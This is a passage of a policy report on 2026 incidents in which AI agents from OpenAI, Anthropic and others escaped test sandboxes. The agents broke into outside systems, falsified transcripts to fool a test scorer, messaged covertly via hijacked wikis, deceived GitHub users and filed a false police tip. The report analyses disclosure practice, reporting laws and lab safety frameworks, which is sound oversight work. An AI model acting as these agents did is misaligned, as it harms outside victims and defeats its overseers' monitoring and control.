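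A week later, Anthropic met some of these demands. It released the Mythos 5 transcript, reported its experiments in detail and described how the model had tried to pay for a phone number. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* led with the newly disclosed January case. Anthropic has still only partly answered Casar's question about how often models had left their containers, because its wider search results leave out milder cases.

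In August, Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts that led to the fourth disclosure, but its update of 31 August still reported only three incidents. Anthropic said in that update that its investigation was continuing. It may have been confirming the new case or contacting the people affected, which would be good reasons for a short delay, but it could easily have added that the count might rise.

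Casar also doubted Anthropic's account of how it found the incidents. In July, Anthropic had contrasted itself with OpenAI by stressing that it had found them through a proactive review. The review was proactive in that no victim had complained, but OpenAI's announcement had prompted it. Casar thought nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

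In July, OpenAI faced a different complaint, that it was exaggerating a stunt to make its models sound powerful. Willison counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one online discussion of the announcement. He replied that Hugging Face had reported the break-in independently, so anyone who believed the complaint would also have to believe that the victim was part of the deception. The outside investigation makes the complaint look even weaker. It is more reasonable to suspect that a lab will choose which true facts to emphasise, and an independent report from the victim is a good check on that too.

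### What outsiders found

In September, outside researchers found agent activity that OpenAI had not disclosed. On 4 September, they reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages about cheating on tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026). Within a week, they had identified at least ten more sites that the agents had used. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, put the number at 12 or more.

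In *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, Collins (2026) treated the silence as concealment. According to Geo News' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorised comms* (2026), OpenAI replied that its review of agent activity had so far found nothing that matched the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had also disclosed on 28 July that its agents had used public text-sharing websites and other services without breaking into them.

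This reply has some merit, because a lab can't publish a separate report on every site an agent misuses. But it treats informing the public and informing a site's owner as the same decision. Comparing an episode with the Hugging Face attack may help OpenAI decide whether the public needs a full account, but it is a poor way to decide whether to tell the owner of a wiki. The owner may have to remove the agents' messages and check for other damage, even if the episode looks minor to OpenAI. A short private notice would be enough in most such cases.

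Outsiders can find this activity because agents leave traces on services that keep public records. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used data from a web-scanning service and a Portuguese web archive, and found that AI agents had probed many government sites. The agents had also made two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts, one against a US Department of Education database and one against Canada's national library and archives. The researchers found no case of agents obtaining non-public information.

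The researchers named the agencies. When Anthropic disclosed its own models' activity on US government sites in October, it withheld most of the names to avoid exposing those systems to further risk, according to InternetUA's *Втручання у держресурси США* (2026). Naming an agency does little harm when the attempt failed and revealed no weakness, and it gives the agency's staff a reason to check their logs. Naming one could be dangerous when an agent has found access keys that still work.

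### Regular reporting and shared records

In September, Anthropic promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". The Next Web welcomed the commitment and praised the assessment as unusually specific for a company. But the promise itself included no severity threshold or deadline, and outsiders can't hold Anthropic to criteria they haven't seen.

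The October disclosure suggests that Anthropic is willing to report fairly minor cases. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company's models had submitted real web forms and worked around site restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. InternetUA described one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising on random web pages and reached a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip falsely claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The police treated the message as spam and spent no time on it.

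A rule limited to unauthorised access would have excluded that case, because nobody broke into anything. Yet a false witness statement could waste police time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Useful criteria would cover deception of real people as well as intrusion, and set separate deadlines for telling those affected and telling the public. OpenAI's planned response procedure covers who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves the same gap.

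These arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic reports that the voluntary frameworks it has joined overlap considerably in their core requirements on safety, security and responsible development. Companies can still differ in practice. Meta's and Google's Irregular incidents arose from the same fault that Anthropic had described in July, but Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August, after a news report, and Google did not confirm its own until September.

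Sharing has nevertheless had practical benefits. OpenAI's disclosures prompted Anthropic's search and gave Anthropic details to use in simulating the Hugging Face attack. AISI is working with both companies on its own incident. Labs could also warn one another privately within hours, before they know enough to publish. These warnings would be most useful for faults in shared software or at a shared testing partner, but they shouldn't replace telling the victims.

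Public databases can preserve these accounts after the news coverage fades, but they can list only incidents that labs or outsiders have made public. The AI Incident Database could record the Mythos Preview postings, for instance, because Anthropic had described them in its system card.

The entries are also hard to count. Anthropic groups seven runs into four incidents, while AISI describes 19 actions in ten runs as one incident. Comparing the two organisations' incident totals would therefore show differences in counting method more than differences in agent behaviour.

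Software security has a better system, the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw its own number so that any company using the software can look it up. The list now includes one of the Artifactory flaws that OpenAI's agents found, but there is no equivalent for the agents' behaviour. A common record could give the model, the safeguards in place, the systems touched and the dates of the first action, the first warning and the first notice to a victim. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) argued that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what AI systems have been observed to do. Painter is president of METR, which had proposed in July that labs log such incidents systematically. If labs kept those logs in the same format, they could publish most of an entry immediately and add the victim's name later, or leave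 it out.

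## Reporting the incident to authorities

Officials who learn of an incident can warn other organisations, check that the lab has contained the problem and decide whether the law needs changing. Some laws therefore require AI developers to report serious incidents to a government, whether or not they tell the public. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reported it to the European Union's AI regulators. California officials said state law did not require a report.

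### Who must report, and by when

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines large frontier developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the law sets a fine only for large ones.

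New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. It exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois modelled its SB 315 on California's law. The EU's AI Act applies its reporting duty to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

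| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Already applies |
| What to report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| To whom | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general | AI Office of the European Commission |
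| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief | Without undue delay |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation | Attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | European Commission |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) describes the 72-hour limit as a major difference from California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports the New York fine, and a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft reports the Illinois fines. All three states also give developers only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

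When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. Under the Illinois rule, a developer can't wait to report until it has finished investigating, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident, which leaves more room to argue about which day that was.

A report to California must include only four things: the date of the incident, a brief description, the reasons it qualifies as reportable, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same four, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. A developer that learns more later may amend its California report but doesn't have to.

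### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or changes or copies them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
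- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" in place. This counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". It must also happen in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

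The 2026 incidents caused no known deaths or injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply.

### Whether OpenAI's agents deceived OpenAI

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (July 2026) considered whether the Hugging Face attack met this definition. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but might equally have used every available means to solve the task without trying to hide anything.

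The falsified transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reported in August make it much more likely that the agents deceived OpenAI. The agents were trying to fool a scorer in OpenAI's test, which was plausibly a way of deceiving the company itself.

It is less clear that a scorer counts as "controls or monitoring", since its job was to check answers. But the agents wrongly believed that it also checked their conduct, and they were trying to evade that check. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect its monitoring logs, though the wording arguably covers deception that is meant to subvert monitoring but fails.

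The exception for evaluations probably doesn't cover the falsified records. It covers only behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but this reads the exception too broadly.

The requirement to show a material increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions. They thought an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries was far from a catastrophe. SB 53 also links the increased risk to the deception, and the falsifications investigators found were small, obvious tests. This weakens any argument based on the agents attacking a company without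 human oversight and evading their developer's control, even though the law lists both as routes to catastrophe.

Another obstacle is that SB 53 covers only incidents involving a frontier model. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that public data don't show whether the research model behind most of the attack passed the computing threshold for frontier models. If it didn't, the duty to report would depend on the smaller part that GPT-5.6 Sol played.

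OpenAI therefore had a defensible case for not filing a report, but the case became weaker once it knew about the falsified transcripts.

### The Anthropic and AISI cases

Anthropic's incidents are easier to classify. Mythos 5 deceived outsiders by publishing a malicious package under a name that an employee might trust, but there is no sign that it tried to evade Anthropic's monitoring. Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records without deceiving anyone at Anthropic. Both incidents may have harmed outsiders more directly than a false entry in a transcript, but under SB 53 that harm counts only if someone is hurt or the damage is enormous.

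In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 deceived GitHub users and a project's maintainers by creating false identities and lying about its malicious code. The law's deception category mentions only deception of the developer, so it would probably not apply even if the agent had deceived AISI, which did not develop the model. This is a serious gap, because a government evaluator may be the first to see a new model try to avoid monitoring.

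AISI has no reporting duty under these laws either. It tests models that other organisations train, so it is neither a frontier developer nor a provider. Anthropic and OpenAI could still have to report an incident when someone else runs the test, because SB 53 covers any critical safety incident involving a developer's own frontier model.

| SB 53 condition | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI |
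|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of model weights that causes death or injury | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Not met; nobody known to be hurt | Not met; nobody known to be hurt | Not met; nobody known to be hurt |
| Deception of the developer | Probably met | No sign of it | Not met; agents deceived outsiders |
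| Deception meant to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Arguable | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Test not designed to elicit the deception | Probably met | No relevant deception | No relevant deception |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

### The same cases in New York and Illinois

Arnold and Llerena say that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way California does. The same conclusions would therefore apply in those two states, although neither state's law was in force in July.

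OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. If the new reporting deadlines had applied to the attack, California's would have fallen on 4 August and a 72-hour deadline on 23 July. If a regulator had counted from the security alert of 27 June instead, the deadlines would have been 12 July and 30 June. The 30 June deadline would have been more than a week before the agents began attacking outside companies.

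All three state laws can cover a model that its developer never releases. California's definition depends on the computing power used in training, and its reporting form includes a question about internal use. New York's law is less certain to apply, because it requires a link with the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. But an internal-only model has no such users, so a developer that trained and tested it outside New York might argue that New York's law doesn't apply.

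### The EU and models never released

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks the Hugging Face attack could plausibly count only as harm to property. Even that is doubtful, because "property" in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects.

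The definition fits poorly because its drafters wrote it for AI systems with a particular use, such as a product a hospital buys. Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models later and kept the same definition.

The European Commission's guidelines fill some of the gap by treating a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model as a serious incident. Their examples are cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which is voluntary and which OpenAI has signed, requires a report when a model's involvement leads directly or indirectly to such a breach.

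Neither document binds the courts. But only the Commission enforces these rules on models, so a developer would take a considerable risk by ignoring its interpretation.

Reporting rules are harder to apply to an unreleased model in the EU than in California, because the AI Act mainly applies to models placed on the EU market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released that model publicly on 9 July, two days before agents broke into Hugging Face. LawAI argues that GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, and that a useful report would then have to cover the research model too.

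Anthropic's incident around June would be a harder case, because only an internal research model was involved. On a narrow reading of the Act, the company would have no duty to report it, even though the model broke into outside systems and cloud accounts. The Act gives better grounds for reporting the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, if Anthropic had placed those models on the EU market or was developing them for it. Some legal scholars think a model intended for the EU must comply from the start of development, although regulators can't enforce this until its launch.

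AISI's incident also involved released models. But the agent ran its code only once, inside a bystander's isolated container, and recovered nothing, so it would be hard to call the incident a serious breach. LawAI says it is unclear whether the EU duty covers near misses.

### What labs reported and how officials responded

LawAI reports that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but not about an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby software, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks the uncertain definition may partly explain this.

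The RubyGems incident weakens the case that EU law worked well in July. Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack by then, so regulators could easily have learned of it without OpenAI's report. A reporting duty is more useful when it brings regulators incidents that nobody else has noticed.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The site also reported that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. At the same hearing, state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

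Snow spoke 16 days before the two reports on the attack came out. His statement is good evidence of how Cal OES understood the law at that point, but not of how it would treat the falsified transcripts.

A lab could still have filed a report voluntarily without the public knowing, because nobody can obtain these reports through a public records request (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary without company names, so outsiders may eventually learn how many reports it reviewed but not who filed them. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg in July that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but this doesn't establish that it filed a report under SB 53.

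Large frontier developers also have to send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could alert the state to agents getting around controls inside a lab. But each developer decides which assessments to make, and LawAI warns that a developer that assesses its risks less thoroughly will have less to report.

State officials can use other powers to obtain information. On 2 October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The attorney general sued the company in November, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

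### Other duties and federal action

SB 53's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, such as California's requirement that companies disclose data breaches. That requirement would normally fall first on the company that held the data, such as the one from which Opus 4.7 downloaded user records. But a company that hasn't noticed a theft can't warn its users, so it may depend on the lab to tell it promptly.

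Securities law may require a listed company to tell investors about an incident that matters to its business. A small break-in during a test might not qualify, but a long halt to training or a major lawsuit could. These rules exist to protect investors, so officials would learn little from the disclosures about why an agent misbehaved.

Federal action does not appear to have overridden the state reporting duties. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law when Mission Local reported on the incidents in September. An executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models, and Duball reported that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, but a voluntary scheme does not obviously conflict with a state duty to report.

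California can also accept federal reporting in place of its own. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard breaks state law if it fails to meet it. California could therefore make a voluntary federal standard binding on developers that opt in. Illinois has a similar process that also covers safety measures and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

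### Audits required by law

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Starting on 1 January 2028, each developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it is following its safety framework. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. Carahsoft says the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state. The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years.

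An annual audit is too slow to interrupt an incident, but it could reveal weaknesses that make one more likely. An auditor could ask who has authority to stop a run and whether staff followed the rules after earlier alerts. Unlike METR's review of OpenAI, this would be a regular check that a lab can't decline. The audit's value will depend partly on the developer's framework, because an auditor who checks compliance with a vague promise may find nothing wrong.

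California doesn't yet require such audits. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for approving independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave officials until May 2027 to publish criteria for approving those organisations. It also asked for advice on placing them inside large labs to carry out periodic audits.

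### Whether to report more

The same order included a request for officials to recommend a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover the recent loss-of-control cases. On 18 November, the state published recommendations for wider incident reporting, mandatory independent checks during training and development, and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are proposals, so the existing definition still applies.

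OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it opposed before its own agents attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The best argument for a wider definition is that the current one requires developers to know too much before they report. They have to decide whether a model was deceptive and whether the deception increased the risk of a catastrophe. As Arnold and Llerena argue, officials need reports partly to help answer such questions. Waiting for deaths or a billion dollars in damage also makes little sense, because the government would hear about a disaster of that size anyway.

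LawAI proposes basing the duty to report on events that staff can observe. A developer would have to report an autonomous cyberattack, a model getting around its controls, or unauthorised access to unreleased weights, even if nobody was harmed. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training and those below the computing threshold. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid the duty by not looking.

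Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report what its staff found on 27 June, because agents had already got around their isolation. A short report probably wouldn't have enabled Cal OES to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but preparing it might have brought the evidence to someone more senior than the on-call staff who advised against stopping the run.

A wider rule could also help other labs. LawAI wants Cal OES to be able to send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same weakness. Such alerts would have suited the Irregular incidents, which affected four labs.

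Cal OES told Mission Local that the state never meant SB 53 to cover all security incidents at AI companies, which is the main argument for a narrower law. An agency that receives hundreds of minor reports may miss an important one. Reporting also takes staff time during an emergency and puts details of unpatched flaws in one place, which would attract hackers. If every report risks a fine or a lawsuit, labs may search their records less thoroughly. Lawmakers could also write rules that suit the 2026 incidents but fit later ones badly. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (2026) on SB 53, warns that acting too early can lock in ineffective policies, but also calls for the state to receive enough information about serious incidents.

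The worry about volume is much stronger for near misses than for successful attacks on outsiders. Anthropic's wider transcript search found only four incidents of that severity, but automated searches could find a great many near misses as labs run more agents.

LawAI would limit near-miss reports to those that the developer considers important to public safety, public health or national security. That would keep the number of reports down, but it relies on the judgement that failed at OpenAI in June. Staff who thought an incident too minor to stop a test would probably also think it too minor to report. A safer rule would require a report whenever an agent crosses a defined boundary, and let labs group the less serious cases into a periodic summary.

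Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could require a simple notice first and the details later when a full report would distract staff from containing an incident. LawAI also proposes that the EU protect developers from sanctions for incidents they report, as aviation regulators do. Such protection would make labs more willing to look for incidents, but it should not excuse them from telling victims or repairing the damage.

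Even LawAI's broader definition applies only to developers. A government evaluator such as AISI would still have no duty to report a test that it had connected to the open internet, unless its own government imposed a separate rule.

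## What labs' safety frameworks promise and who decides inside the lab

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, policies that say which risks they measure and what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI had two in force in July 2026. Much of what went wrong that month broke no clear promise in either, because OpenAI had written them mainly for models it was preparing to release to customers.

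### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat.

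OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that crosses its High threshold without adequate safeguards. A model that crosses the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified the safeguards.

In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It counts as Critical if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

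OpenAI's framework partly covers models that the company does not release. It applies to important internal agents if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. OpenAI can also assess a model partway through training if it expects severe risks to arise before release. A model rated High for cybersecurity capability needs safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", but OpenAI does not define "large-scale".

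OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, exists to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its threshold for harm is lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around oversight. Its security measures include running models in sandboxes with outbound access restricted by default. It also summarises an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which staff assess an incident's severity, contain it, look for the root cause and decide whether the law requires a report.

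### Why the promises barely reached the tests

In 2025 OpenAI warned that a model able to bypass sandboxes and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". An appendix to its Preparedness Framework suggests limiting agents' internet access and credentials, having another AI system supervise their actions, and recording those actions in a database that nobody can edit. But OpenAI presented these as examples and did not commit to using any of them.

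In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), AI Lab Watch welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not said how certain it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

The strictest requirements depend on how capable a model is, which OpenAI finds out by testing it, so those requirements may not yet apply during the test. OpenAI promised to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, but did not promise to finish them before testing.

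The same framework calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, with the best available tools. This is a sensible way to measure what a determined attacker could get from the model, but it makes the test more dangerous. The framework has no rule about where such a test must run.

A better rule would set a test's containment by the highest level of ability the model might plausibly reach, and relax it if the results allow. OpenAI moved towards this on 7 August, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, its next model, and applied its strictest security to work involving the model. It confirmed the Critical rating only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, which made Astra the first model at that level.

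It is less clear how OpenAI should have rated the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale, as High. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts thought the attack indicated Critical ability. They have a good argument under the definition, since the agents planned and carried out a long attack using previously unknown flaws, without being told to target Hugging Face.

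There are two reasons to doubt that the research model met OpenAI's definition of Critical. Hugging Face may not have been as well defended as the definition requires, since the agents found valid user credentials in public. Hundreds of agents also pooled their work, whereas OpenAI rates individual models. If the model was Critical, OpenAI should have halted its development, but it could only apply this rule once it had recognised the danger. OpenAI withdrew the model within a week of the July alert.

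### Broken promises and missing ones

The table compares OpenAI's conduct with its commitments in force in July. This helps distinguish broken commitments, which someone needs to enforce, from commitments the lab never made, which would require a better framework.

| Subject | Commitment in force | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development of Critical models | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards | OpenAI had rated no model Critical | No clear breach |
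| Access to systems | For High models, limit access to what each job needs | Many research workloads shared one login to the package store | Arguable; the rule seems aimed mainly at employees |
| Security alerts | For High models, respond "rapidly" with on-call staff at all hours | Staff let the run continue on 27 June and took about five and a half hours to begin stopping runs on 19 July | Arguable; OpenAI set no time limit |
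| Failing safeguards | Check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient | A team saw forbidden internet access in May, but no wider review is known before July | Probably a breach, if the promise covers research |
| Containment | Sandboxes with restricted outbound access by default | OpenAI had both, and agents got around them | Kept, but the controls failed |
| Telling affected outsiders | Consider whether outreach is "advisable" | OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection | No firm promise to break |
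| Public account of an incident | None beyond legal duties | OpenAI published a notice in July and a full report in August | Did more than it had promised |

The commitment to review failing safeguards is the most serious of these. OpenAI could reply that this commitment appears in a passage about deployed models and so did not apply to a training sandbox. That may be a fair reading, but it would mean OpenAI had no public commitment to act when it learned that agents in training were getting around its controls.

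Several other commitments are too vague to test. For example, nobody can show that OpenAI failed to respond "rapidly" without knowing how fast that is. This vagueness matters more now that California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, because a regulator can do little to enforce a vague promise.

### What OpenAI has changed since

In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, 11 days after it found that Astra might have reached that level.

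By then, some of Astra's training and evaluations met OpenAI's new security requirements, while much of the other work remained paused. This seems consistent with the promise to halt development until OpenAI had specified safeguards. But OpenAI specified these safeguards itself, in the same few weeks, and the framework does not require anyone outside the company to agree that they are good enough.

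OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

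Outsiders can check a figure such as 35 seconds much more easily than the word "rapidly", but that figure covers only the time after someone gives the order. On 27 June nobody gave the order, so a faster switch would have made no difference.

Neither the July notice nor the August reports committed OpenAI to a deadline for telling affected outsiders about future incidents. Government guidance may fill some of this gap. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October for handling incidents during training. A White House task force also said that month that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Labs could turn such practices into commitments that others can check by writing them into their frameworks with deadlines.

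### The other labs' frameworks

The labs borrowed from one another, which may help explain why their frameworks have similar gaps. OpenAI says it drew on Meta's framework when setting criteria for which risks to track, and that its own reports on models' abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment and relies more on published goals and regular Risk Reports. The August 2026 Risk Report covers how Anthropic monitors its internal coding agents. Anthropic says the report also describes sandboxes or action filters for the most autonomous agents, and automated review of changes to infrastructure code.

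These protections cover models used inside the company, but the July disclosures concerned tests at an outside partner. The incidents are therefore better evidence of a gap in Anthropic's policies than of a broken promise. The practices Anthropic issued for testers at the end of August fill much of that gap, but they do not include notifying outsiders whose systems an agent has accessed.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case (a structured argument that the risks are acceptable) before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's critical levels. It also calls for a safety case before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A hacking exercise at a testing partner, like the one in which Gemini broke into three companies, is neither a release nor large-scale internal use.

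Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, focused on catastrophic cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Meta would stop developing a model that reached the critical risk level and hold back the release of one that reached the high level. xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, also covers loss of control. It lists steps the company may take in an emergency, such as contacting law enforcement or temporarily shutting a system down, but the wording does not commit xAI to taking them. A break-in at one company would fall far below the scale of harm that both frameworks address.

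### Who decides at OpenAI

On paper, safety decisions at OpenAI start with the Safety Advisory Group. This group of safety leaders from across the company assesses models' abilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

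The advisory group has limited independence. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members and its chair for one-year terms. They can reject its recommendations or decide without it, and under the framework the group has no power to "filibuster". The group is also supposed to recommend steps that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. That standard is reasonable when a product is almost ready, but it is a poor guide when nobody yet knows how far a problem extends.

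OpenAI designed this structure for slow decisions about releases. On 27 June, however, on-call staff "advised" that stopping the run was not required, according to OpenAI. The company has not said who received this advice, who had the authority to overrule it, or who approved the return to hacking tests on 7 July. The Preparedness Framework does not assign anyone the decision to stop a run or to resume such tests.

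It also leaves open who may approve a test with safeguards switched off. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, has argued that people were responsible for switching them off in the OpenAI incident and that talk of a rogue AI distracts from this. Governance Intelligence, which quoted him, thinks that such approvals are becoming a matter for boards. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press calls the incident a "foreseeable governance failure rooted in private decision-making", because OpenAI chose the model, the goal and which safeguards to leave out.

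The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that OpenAI's nonprofit must answer for what happened. It points out that state attorneys general obtained commitments from OpenAI about safety decisions when the company restructured, and that the nonprofit kept full control over those decisions.

A board committee can decide in advance who may remove safeguards, who may stop a run and what staff must report upwards, though it can't be expected to judge security alerts as they come in. The campaigners' argument is persuasive on these points, because the lack of clear rules was visible before the attack. The committee oversaw OpenAI's review of the incident, but its part in the earlier arrangements also deserves examination, preferably by someone outside the committee.

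The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that in July OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team, which had been responsible for the framework. OpenAI described this as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing. Its May framework had listed a Head of Preparedness among those who could propose changes. Other teams may have taken over the work, but recording who is responsible for what matters more after a reorganisation.

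### Who decides at Anthropic

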